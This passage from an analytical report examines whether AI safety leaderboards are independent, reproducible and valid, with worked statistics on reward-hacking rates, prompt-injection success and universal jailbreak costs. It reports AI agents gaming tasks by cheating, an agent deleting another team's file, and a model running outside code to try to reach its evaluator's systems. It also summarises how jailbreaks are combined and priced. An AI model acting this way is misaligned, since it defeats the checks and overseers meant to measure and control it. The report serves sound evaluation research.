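The scores show no obvious sign of favouritism. On the leaderboard based on the work of Knight and colleagues, which Scale last updated in September 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tied for 12th place among 26 models. Its risk score was 40, compared with 13 for the safest model and 21 for an older Meta model. But Scale may have tested many of these models before the investment, so the scores are weak evidence about its effect.

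The method also limits how much Scale's staff could help Meta. Three judge models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answer the yes-or-no questions about each reply, and the majority decides. These developers also have models on the leaderboard, but two versions of Google's judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came close to the bottom despite any advantage Google might have from supplying a judge. The choice of questions is harder to check for bias, and Scale doesn't mention on the leaderboard that Meta has a stake in the company.

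Evidence from finance suggests that a rater's owners can influence its ratings. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied two shareholders that together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to bonds from companies in which these shareholders had important investments. The difference was larger when the investments were larger or older. Meta's stake in Scale is about twice their combined stake, and Scale scores Meta's own models. That is a good reason to watch for the same effect, but it isn't evidence that Scale has changed a score.

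Scale also sells training data to developers whose models it ranks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) argued that this could bias the results even if everyone acted honestly. If the same experts write a developer's training examples and later grade its model, they may prefer answers that sound like their own. Bansal and Maini did not see this effect in Scale's rankings at the time, so they simulated it.

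One study used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for the experts at two data companies. It trained one copy of a small model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had GPT-4o and Claude each compare the two copies on 805 questions. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 51% of the time, and Claude preferred its own copy 61% of the time. On the kind of rating scale Chatbot Arena used, GPT-4o's copy led by 7 points when GPT-4o graded, and Claude's copy led by 81 points when Claude graded.

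The choice of grader clearly mattered, but the experiment can't show which grader was biased because nobody knew how good the two copies were. Bansal and Maini report a self-bias of about 11% for Claude and 13% for GPT-4o, but both figures are the same 93-vote difference divided by different totals. One fair grader and one biased grader would produce the same pattern. The graders were also AI models asked for a general preference, and human experts answering specific safety questions might well be less swayed by style.

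### Gray Swan's partners and everyone else

Gray Swan's tracker allows a rough check of a vendor's scores. If Gray Swan favoured its partners, their models should score better than their safety warrants. The table shows the lowest and highest rates reported on two of the tracker's benchmarks and in a contest held in November 2026. Lower rates are better.

| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
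| Indirect prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% (Google DeepMind, a customer and contest sponsor) | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% (Nvidia, which helped build most of the benchmarks) |
| Reward hacking, share of runs | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% (OpenAI, a customer) | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% (Google DeepMind) |
| November contest, per attempt | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% (OpenAI) | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 11.4% (Nvidia) |

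Companies with ties to Gray Swan have both the best and the worst results, so a critic could cite the left column and a defender could cite the right one. Comparing partners with everyone else is difficult because so many large developers are partners. xAI and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, have no publicly known tie to Gray Swan. xAI did badly on reward hacking, and Moonshot AI did badly on prompt injection. But Gray Swan names only a few of its customers, so even these two may have ties that aren't public.

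Nvidia's results are only weak evidence in Gray Swan's favour, because Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so a poor safety score for one model does little harm to its business.

The good results of OpenAI and Anthropic are also hard to interpret, because developers that care more about safety may be more likely to hire outside testers. A tester's customers would then look better even if the tester graded every developer the same way.

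For example, suppose half of all developers invest heavily in safety and have a break rate of 2%, while the other half invest little and have a break rate of 10%. Suppose also that 90% of the heavy investors and 20% of the others hire Gray Swan. Even if Gray Swan shows no favouritism, its customers will have an average break rate of about 3.5%, compared with 9.1% for other developers.

The prompt-injection competition is somewhat better evidence, because the models had false names when participants attacked them and a program decided most outcomes. Anthropic had the most robust model and Google DeepMind the least robust. Google DeepMind is also a Gray Swan customer, but it seems to have been less involved in this competition. Of the 31 people who wrote the paper with Dziemian, 17 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and none worked for Google DeepMind.

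The difference between the two models was probably real, but using false names can't rule out an advantage for developers that helped design the scenarios or had practised on similar attacks.

### A study that could settle it

If Gray Swan published the dates of its contracts, researchers could repeat the bond study's method, using an unrelated evaluator as the benchmark. Suppose a developer became a customer and its break rate then fell from 10% to 4% on Gray Swan's tests, but only from 10% to 7% on the other evaluator's. The extra three-point drop could come from lenient grading, or from practice on attacks that Gray Swan had sold to the developer.

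An experiment could separate these explanations. Several evaluators, including vendors and nonprofits, would score the same models under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | Does the evaluator know whose model it is? |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | The developer | Yes |
| Assigned, named | A central fund, at random | Yes |
| Assigned, blind | A central fund, at random | No |

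Each evaluator would work under all three arrangements, scoring a randomly chosen set of models under each. If evaluators gave better scores when developers hired them than when the fund assigned them named models, the cause would be the developer's power to choose and pay them. If scores changed when the fund hid the names, evaluators would be responding to the developer's reputation, or perhaps hoping for future work. Developers shouldn't receive practice attacks during the study, because better preparation could look like lenient grading.

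The evaluators should run a fixed test and a test of their own design on every model. A bias that appeared only in their own tests would come from the choice of what to measure. It would also help to include a few models whose safeguards the researchers had secretly weakened by a known amount. In Gujarat, the engineers' readings showed what the auditors should have reported. AI safety has no equivalent measurement, but an evaluator that misses a planted flaw has clearly made a mistake.

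The study would need about 6,700 independent attempts under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of telling a true break rate of 4% from one of 5%. That is feasible, since the prompt-injection competition collected about 272,000 attempts. Finding enough evaluators and models would be harder, and it matters because thousands of attempts by one company show only how that company behaves.

To keep the models anonymous, the researchers would also have to remove identifying clues from the replies before anyone graded them. Bansal and Maini showed that users of a blind ranking could sometimes identify a model by asking it what it was.

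Vendors might refuse to take part in a study that could embarrass them. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had the same reason to refuse, but more of them volunteered than the researchers could use, probably because the central fund paid nearly twice the usual fee.

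## Can an outsider reproduce the scores?

Auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when engineers came back and repeated some of their readings. The closest equivalent for a safety scorecard is to rerun the same test on the same models. This would expose mistakes and invented numbers, but a badly designed test would give the same bad result. A stricter check is to repeat the publisher's method with new items, which shows whether the scores depend on the particular questions the publisher wrote. An outsider who can do neither can still check whether other scorecards rank the models in a similar order.

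Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, describes official US guidance that distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. According to the guidance, the two can differ. A rerun checks only accuracy on the fixed set. Buyers care more about accuracy on similar questions in general, since their users won't ask the ones on the test.

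### What a rerun needs

An outsider who wants to rerun a test exactly needs seven things from the publisher:

- the test items
- the full prompts, including any standing instructions to the model
- the exact version of the model, and which company hosted it
- the settings, such as how random the model's answers are and how long it may reason
- whether filters and guardrails were on
- the judge model and its instructions
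- the raw answers

Test settings can easily change a model's score by more than the gap between two neighbours in a ranking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* described an Epoch AI analysis in which the same model scored from 74% to 80% on a science test, depending on the configuration. For agents, changing only the software that connects the model to its tools moved GPT-5's coding score by up to 11 percentage points. The choice of hosting company made an even larger difference for GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, which scored around 80% through some hosts and less than 40% through others. Epoch AI traced differences between hosts to faults like cut-off answers and wrongly transmitted settings.

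Those tests measured ability. On a safety test, an empty or cut-off answer would probably count as harmless, so a badly hosted model could look safer than it is.

The publishers in the table release quite different parts of the list.

| Publisher | Test items | Conditions it describes | Results it releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Private | What each percentage counts, and how many attempts it covers | Charts and their data, free to reuse with credit |
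| Cisco | Its own attack data, sorted by a published taxonomy | No added guardrails, though some cloud filters stay on | Numbers of refused and successful prompts for each type of attack |
| Microsoft | Public datasets | No jailbreaks; guardrails off for most tests; HarmBench's own judges | Scores for each dataset |
| Artificial Analysis | Four public tests and one of its own | Developers' own services; open-weight models run locally without safety filters | Index scores, updated for new models |
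| FAR.AI | Attacks built from publicly documented techniques, with some held back | The same attacks on every model | A technical report with its taxonomy, cost method and excerpts from jailbreaks |

Microsoft's leaderboard is the easiest to rerun. Microsoft downloads the questions from their original public sources and uses HarmBench's own evaluators to grade replies to HarmBench's requests. The guardrails Microsoft leaves on for the test of weapons-related knowledge don't target biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, so they probably affect the scores less than one might expect.

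Even without the prompts, a reader can calculate a margin of error from Cisco's counts. Sambamoorthy and colleagues don't name a judge model in their announcement, but they refer readers to a methodology page. Artificial Analysis adds its initials to the names of the public tests it runs, as in "FORTRESS-AA", which suggests that it has adapted them. Its results may therefore not match Scale AI's for the same model.

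Outsiders can recompute an average from the data that Gray Swan releases, but they can't put the same questions to a model. If Gray Swan also released the models' raw answers, outsiders could grade them again without paying to run the models. HELM Safety publishes the answers from the models it tests, so publishing them is clearly feasible for ordinary requests, though a publisher would have to remove any answer that gave real help with a weapon.

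### Secret test items

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents developers from training on them. Microsoft acknowledges this risk for public items. The scorecard that outsiders can check most easily is therefore also the easiest for developers to prepare for. Publishing attacks that defeat safeguards against chemical weapons would also make those attacks available to anyone who wanted to use them.

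But secrecy can hide bad questions. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, were broken. OpenAI's AI agents and human reviewers could find the faults because they could read the tasks. A private benchmark might have just as many faults, and only its publisher could find them.

One partial remedy is for the publisher to give a sealed copy of the items to a second organisation, which reruns a random part of the test and reports whether the scores match. Gray Swan has already shared its full prompt-injection contest data with two government institutes, so it could presumably do the same for the tracker. Readers would then have to trust two organisations, but that is safer than trusting one, as long as the second doesn't depend on the first for money.

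A publisher can also release a sample of its test items, as Gray Swan did with 95 attacks from the contest. Somebody else should draw the sample at random, because a publisher choosing for itself would pick its best items. If an outsider checks as few as 30 random items and finds no faults, the share of faulty items in the whole set is probably below 10%.

A third approach is controlled access. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announces a Google DeepMind trial of cryptographically secure environments, meant to build trust in proprietary benchmarks. In principle, a test can run in such an environment without the developer seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the model's inner workings. This would stop a developer from copying the test, but it can't show whether the questions are good.

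A publisher could also post a cryptographic fingerprint of its test items today, then release the harmless ones a year later when it replaces them. Anyone could then recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the publisher hadn't changed the items after seeing the results. Dangerous items would still have to go to a trusted second party.

### New items, same method

When CalypsoAI replaced its attacks, its average score dropped by 12.5%, so new attacks can change the level of the scores. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found that models' cheating was quite sensitive to even simple variations in the prompt, and concluded that such tests are noisy and easy to game.

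*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, measured how explicit instructions affect cheating by testing 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. For four models, a prompt against cheating increased the rate. An outsider who repeated a reward-hacking test with slightly firmer instructions could therefore get a much lower rate without either test being wrong.

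A publisher can prepare for this by writing several versions of each item and reporting how much the score varies between them. If the models rank the same across versions, a buyer can rely on the ranking even though the percentages change.

### Changing the judge

Bansal and Maini's experiment on graders also shows that changing only the judge can move a score by about 12 points. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers won 51% of its comparisons when GPT-4o graded them and about 39% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Judges should disagree less when the question is a narrower one about safety.

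The evidence on cheating is more encouraging. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching agents that cheat on programming problems and checked them against human review. A judge model was highly effective in unambiguous cases. *EvilGenie* also hides a random 30% of each problem's test cases from the agent, up to ten, to catch solutions that work only on the visible ones, but these hidden tests added little to what the judge found.

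Many safety questions are ambiguous, and people disagree about them. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, based on five sets of real ratings that covered toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. The usual three to five human raters per item were often too few to compare two models reproducibly. Capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten raters. A publisher that validates its judge model against three people may therefore be using an unstable standard.

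Differences between judges matter most for the safest models. Suppose a judge catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers. If the true failure rate is p, the reported rate is s·p + f·(1 − p). Now suppose two judges both catch 90% of failures, but one never flags harmless answers and the other flags 3% of them. For a model that fails 1% of the time, the reported rates are 0.9% and 3.9%. For a model that fails 60% of the time, they are 54% and 55.2%.

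So changing the judge could quadruple the rate for a model near the top of a ranking and hardly change it for one near the bottom. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% on Gray Swan's reward-hacking test suggests that the grader raises few false alarms, at least for that model, but it doesn't show how much cheating the grader misses. The UK AI Security Institute treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

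Reviews of the same benchmark can report very different rates of cheating. Kouremetis lists three figures for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The US standards institute found cheating in 0.3% of logs, another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful runs. The reviews covered different models, and the lowest figure is a share of all logs, not just successful runs, so differences in how the reviews judged cheating can't explain the whole gap. A reader who saw one of these figures without its definition would have little idea how common cheating is.

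### Can 0.8% and 4.1% be told apart?

On Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. In one task, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. Astra's rate is about a fifth of Opus's, but the difference could be due to chance if the number of runs is small.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The total is probably above 125 runs per model. One variant per scenario would give exactly 125 runs, and Astra's 0.8% would be a single run, but every score would then have to be a multiple of 0.8%, and 4.1% isn't. Some scenarios must therefore have more than one variant, or some runs didn't count.

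If we assume 125 anyway, Astra would have cheated once and Opus 5.5 about five times. If the two models were equally likely to cheat, a gap at least that large would occur about 21% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence that Astra is better.

Faisal also gives a confidence interval for Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%. Astra's score of 0.8% lies just below that range, but it is uncertain too. One cheat in 125 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.4%, so the two ranges overlap a lot.

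If the interval is for 95% confidence, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. Gray Swan may have done many more runs, but repeating the same task five times doesn't give five independent pieces of evidence. A model that misbehaves on a task once will probably misbehave on it again, so new scenarios would add more information than further repeats.

With roughly 350 independent runs per model, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true rates were 0.8% and 4.1%. Gray Swan may be able to do better with its own data, because both models faced the same scenarios and comparing them scenario by scenario removes some of the noise. Faisal reports that it publishes results for each model and environment, so outsiders could attempt a rougher version of this comparison.

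Chance can't explain the gap on the tracker between 0.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8%, and it probably can't explain the drop from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. A buyer can use the test to separate models that rarely cheat from those that often do, but should treat Astra and Opus 5.5 as roughly tied.

When evaluators publish counts, outsiders can easily check whether a difference between scores is larger than the margin of error. The UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs in its cybersecurity tests, or 14.1%, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. GPT-5.5's rate of 11.4% is within that margin, so the data don't show that GPT-5.5 cheats less.

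### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

The attacks that FAR.AI prices on its July 2026 leaderboard are "universal jailbreaks", which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber attacks. Someone who finds one can reuse it, so it is much more serious than an attack that works only once.

FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. It then tested each of four models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided attacks, across chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

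| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI doesn't make clear whether the expert figures include the random finds, but the two columns add up exactly to its totals, which suggests they don't. If so, 77% of the expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. For cyber threats alone, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok cost $24.

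Sampling error can't explain a difference between 448 and none, but finding none in 1,000 random attacks doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If each attack has a probability p of being a universal jailbreak, the probability that all 1,000 fail is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so FAR.AI's result gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok's rate was at least 20 times higher.

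At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would still succeed about once in 330 tries. That possibility also makes the cost figure less certain. The published costs for Grok and Gemini seem to be the price of the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. If $14,200 is likewise roughly the price of 1,000 attacks, an average cost of around $4,700 per jailbreak would still be consistent with the data for the two strongest models.

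The 0.3% limit applies only to random combinations of the techniques that FAR.AI chose. FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back and left complex, adaptive ones out of the first version of its standard. The limit therefore doesn't measure the chances of an attacker with a new idea. A model can also score zero and still have given harmful answers, because an attack that worked on half the requests would not count. FAR.AI says the leaderboard doesn't certify any model as secure.

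An outsider would find it hard to repeat the exact attacks, because FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report. Repeating the method is more realistic because the techniques are public. Another group could draw its own 1,000 random combinations and check whether Grok again fails at a rate of about 6%. That group would need to handle its results with the same care.

### Do separate scorecards agree?

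Different scorecards seldom cover the same version of a model and the same hazard, so close comparisons are rare. The table shows three models that appear in more than one set of published results.

| Model | Results |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reward hacking: 4.1% (Gray Swan), 11% (CheatBench) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Universal jailbreaks: none (FAR.AI). Prompt injection within 15 attempts: 20.0% (Gray Swan). Cheating on cybersecurity tasks: 12.6% (UK AI Security Institute) |
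| GPT-5.4 | Multi-turn attacks: 24.7% (Cisco). Cheating on cybersecurity tasks: 14.1% (UK AI Security Institute) |

Only Opus 5.5 has two scores for roughly the same hazard, and its rate was nearly three times as high on CheatBench as on Gray Swan's test. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol don't contradict one another, because a model can resist requests for help with weapons and still follow instructions in a hostile email.

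The two reward-hacking tests covered different versions of OpenAI's Astra. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported that Astra had the lowest cheating rate of any model in CheatBench's September 2026 results, at 48.2%. Gray Swan tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November and found that it cheated in 0.8% of runs. Some of the sixtyfold gap may be improvement, but the tests also count different things as cheating. CheatBench places bait, such as an answer somebody else has already worked out, where the agent will find it, and doesn't expressly forbid the agent to use it. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench co-author, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the behaviour.

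Scores also depend on the mix of tasks. Infobae reported that Claude Fable 5.1 cheated 5% of the time on some game-related tasks and 100% of the time on knowledge work such as writing reports. The same model would have looked much more honest on a benchmark with more games.

The two tests gave more similar results for xAI's Grok, which did badly on both. Grok 4.6 had the worst rate on CheatBench in September, at 81.5%. Anthropic's models also tend to do well on tests of this kind. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 older models tasks with tempting shortcuts, and found that the rate at which they took the shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

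For jailbreaks, FAR.AI's ranking and the combined scores calculated earlier from Cisco's study of slightly older models both put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google, and Google ahead of xAI. A random ordering of the four companies would match FAR.AI's this well one time in twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but four companies aren't many, and newer versions of the models could change the order.

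Rankings agree much less across hazards, even within one scorecard. In the Gray Swan results that Whitehead reported, Google DeepMind ranked first for prompt injection but behind OpenAI and Anthropic for reward hacking. So two scorecards that rank different models as safest may both be accurate if they test different hazards. Conflicting results for the same model version and hazard would be more worrying, and publishers could make these easier to find by agreeing on a few models that they all test.

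### Obstacles to outside testing

Someone who sends a model thousands of requests for help with weapons looks much like an attacker to the company hosting it. If the terms of service forbid attempts to get round safeguards, they also forbid this research unless the developer makes an exception, and the developer can suspend the account halfway through the test. NPR described a lopsided balance of power between AI companies and their outside evaluators, who have no uniform rules to rely on. Bak-Coleman describes a fear of losing future access among established evaluators, and that fear is probably worse for a university student with one account and no contract.

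A formal exemption for good-faith research would help, but it would need limits. A developer can reasonably ask testers to register, keep dangerous answers secure and report serious flaws before publishing them, but it shouldn't be able to withdraw the exemption because it dislikes the findings.

Testing agents also requires secure equipment. In one of the UK institute's tests, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems, and The Decoder reported that this might have worked if those systems had been less secure. A small research group that reran an agent test on an ordinary office network could cause a real incident.

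The models also change. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in July, CheatBench reported on Grok 4.6 in September, and Gray Swan's December tracker included Grok 4.7. Once a developer withdraws a version that only it hosts, nobody else can repeat the test. Open-weight models don't have this problem, because anyone can keep a copy.

Responsible disclosure makes exact reruns even harder. FAR.AI gave each company its full findings before publication so that the company could correct errors and improve its safeguards. If a rerun found fewer jailbreaks, an outsider couldn't easily tell whether FAR.AI had overstated the problem or the developer had fixed it. Developers could solve this by keeping each tested version available to approved evaluators for a year or so, with the filters it had when tested.

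## Do the scores measure safety?

Some researchers would doubt that a scorecard's numbers measure safety even if its publisher had no ties to any developer and an outsider had reproduced all its results. They object to methods that vendors, universities and government institutes all use, so a more independent publisher wouldn't fix the problem.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people often use attack success rates to decide which system is safer when the rates can't support that conclusion. All six authors work at Microsoft, which itself ranks models by how they respond to harmful requests.

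### How many tries the attacker gets

Gray Swan's public contests had an overall success rate of 2.8% per message. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 2.8% and K = 15, this probability is about 35%. Under the same assumptions, Claude Opus 5's score of 2.0% within 15 attempts would imply a success rate of about 0.13% per attempt.

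Real attempts aren't independent, though, so the formula can be badly wrong. For a few models, developers have published rates for one attempt and for many attempts on the same test, which lets anyone compare the formula's prediction with the measured rate.

| Model | Measured, one attempt | Measured, many attempts | Formula's prediction for many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
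| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |

The first three rows come from an Anthropic system card quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The Decoder reported the figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6. The formula predicts more successes than were measured in every row. It is also inaccurate in reverse, since Sol's 20.0% would imply 1.5% per attempt, less than half the measured rate.

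The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 14% of the time in 22% of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate per attempt is then 3.1%. An attacker with 15 attempts will succeed in about 90% of the weak scenarios and none of the others, so the success rate within 15 attempts is only about 20%. These rates almost exactly match Sol's, although other patterns would fit them too.

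Attackers also differ. Gray Swan's contest figures imply an average of about 1,260 attempts per participant. If everyone had made that many attempts with a 2.8% chance of success each time, practically all would have succeeded at least once, but only 26% did. Many presumably gave up early, and some were much better than others.

But a determined attacker can use each of the model's responses to improve the next attempt, and so may succeed more often than a fixed set of 15 attacks would suggest.

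Publishers should therefore measure both the one-attempt rate and the many-attempt rate instead of converting one into the other. The one-attempt rate is more useful to a company whose agents will read messages from many strangers who each try once, while a company with a persistent attacker needs the many-attempt rate. FAR.AI avoids part of the problem in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* by estimating the cost of a reliable attack, which rises with the number of attempts needed.

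### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial that wrongly calls a new treatment better because more patients were alive after two years on it than after three years on the old one. They found much the same mistake in research on jailbreaks. One study reported that its new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an older one. But the new attack could pick the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the older one got a single reply. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be.

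They also sent an older Llama model 160 requests from another study, 50 times each, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, the judge model rated at least one reply as harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had scored 88% on the same Llama model, though with a different judge. Much of those methods' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. Jailbreak studies often fail the accuracy condition because of the requests they use. The 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of ten requests about politics, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven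 were borderline. A model that gives useful answers to such requests gets a bad safety score. Judge models can also make more mistakes with one model's replies than with another's, which makes equally safe models look different.

Even a single paper can contain several attack success rates for one model, as Dziemian and colleagues' paper on the Gray Swan competition does.

| What the percentage counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
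|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks as a share of all attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Successes when the researchers reran 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one model | 2.5% | 45% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, out of 37 | 35.1% | 100% |

Claude did better on all three measures, but Gemini's rate is about 17 times Claude's in the first row and less than three times in the last. Gemini was the most vulnerable of the 13 models in the competition itself, but two others did worse on the rerun attacks. The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants tried an attack as often as they liked and submitted it for judging only when they thought it had worked. Successes were 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

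Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. In August 2026, OpenAI published results from its own indirect prompt injection tests of the three versions of GPT-5.6, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Anthropic had published Gray Swan's results for the same versions a few weeks earlier.

| Version | OpenAI's tests, average success rate | Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts |
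|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna is the safest by OpenAI's tests and the least safe by Gray Swan's. The number of attempts can't explain this on its own, because even 15 fully independent attempts, each with a 2.94% chance of success, would have only a 36% chance of producing at least one success. The attacks or the tasks must have affected the versions differently. OpenAI's figures are close together, so it may be fairest to read them as showing that the versions are about equally safe, but a buyer would still draw opposite conclusions from the two columns.

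Developers' reports are even harder to compare. VentureBeat compared four developers' disclosures on prompt injection in 2026 and found that no two matched. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better, on known attacks through connectors to other services. Anthropic reported that attackers who adapted to the model's behaviour succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser. The attacks differed in strength and targeted different kinds of task, so these figures don't show which model is safer.

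These criticisms weaken comparisons between scorecards the most. Within one benchmark on Gray Swan's tracker, every model is tested on the same scenarios with the same number of attempts, so the percentages at least estimate the same kind of quantity.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

A composite score adds another choice to these. The index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 combines five evaluations. Four are the company's versions of public tests, called FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether a model still refuses when common attack techniques are used against it.

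The index is based on a list of risks in five areas, and the first version scores parts of two. It covers offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. Industry partners had said these harms concerned them most. The first version defers data protection, bias, how models treat their users, and malicious actions by agents through software tools.

Artificial Analysis combines the shares of harmful requests refused (r) and harmless requests answered (c) in what it calls a refusal-weighted mean. In its simplest form, that is

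S = w·r + (1 − w)·c, with w greater than ½.

Suppose a cautious model scores 95% on refusals and 70% on the other part of the test, while a more helpful model scores 88% and 95%. The helpful model leads by 91.5 to 82.5 when the two parts are weighted equally, but the cautious model leads by 90.0 to 89.4 when refusals count for 80%.

The kind of average also matters. A weighted harmonic mean, which penalises a model more for being weak on either part, would put the helpful model ahead again at 80%, by 89.3 to 88.7. Both averages are reasonable ways to favour refusals, so when two models are this close, the choice of formula decides which one ranks higher.

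Which of two real models scores higher can depend on how much weight is given to refusing harmful requests and how much to answering harmless ones. On the 2025 leaderboard that uses the test by Knight and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 13.0 and refused 21.1% of harmless requests, while OpenAI's o3 had a risk score of 16.0 and refused 7.4%. If 100 minus the risk score is used as the refusal rate for harmful requests, o3 scores higher when that rate gets less than about 82% of the weight, and Claude scores higher when it gets more. Scale AI ranked them joint first because it ranks on risk alone and the difference in risk was small.

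A buyer can work out what a weight implies. Suppose a share h of the requests a model receives are harmful, each harmful answer costs H, and each needless refusal costs N. The average cost per request is h·H·(1 − r) + (1 − h)·N·(1 − c), so the right weight on refusals is

w = h·H / (h·H + (1 − h)·N).

If one request in a thousand is harmful, a weight of 80% is right for a buyer who thinks a single harmful answer is as bad as about 4,000 needless refusals. That number seems low for help with a nerve agent and much too high for a mildly rude joke. The right weight also depends on who uses the product. An internal tool for accountants might receive one harmful request in a million, while a public chatbot might receive them far more often. No single weight suits both, so publishers should print r and c next to the composite and let buyers apply their own weights.

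### Open and closed models

Whitehead reported that Gray Swan found open models generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones. Part of such a gap may come from differences in the safeguards testers leave in place, rather than from the models themselves. Artificial Analysis, for example, omits safety filters only when testing open-weight models.

Added protection can make a large difference. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.5% in a browser and from 7.0% to 2.1% in a coding environment. Meta reported that its free protective software, LlamaFirewall, cut successful attacks on a public test from 17.6% to 1.75%. Written instructions also help. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that the security company SPLX gave GPT-5 a safety score of 13.6% without a safety-related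 system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and 57.1% with a basic one.

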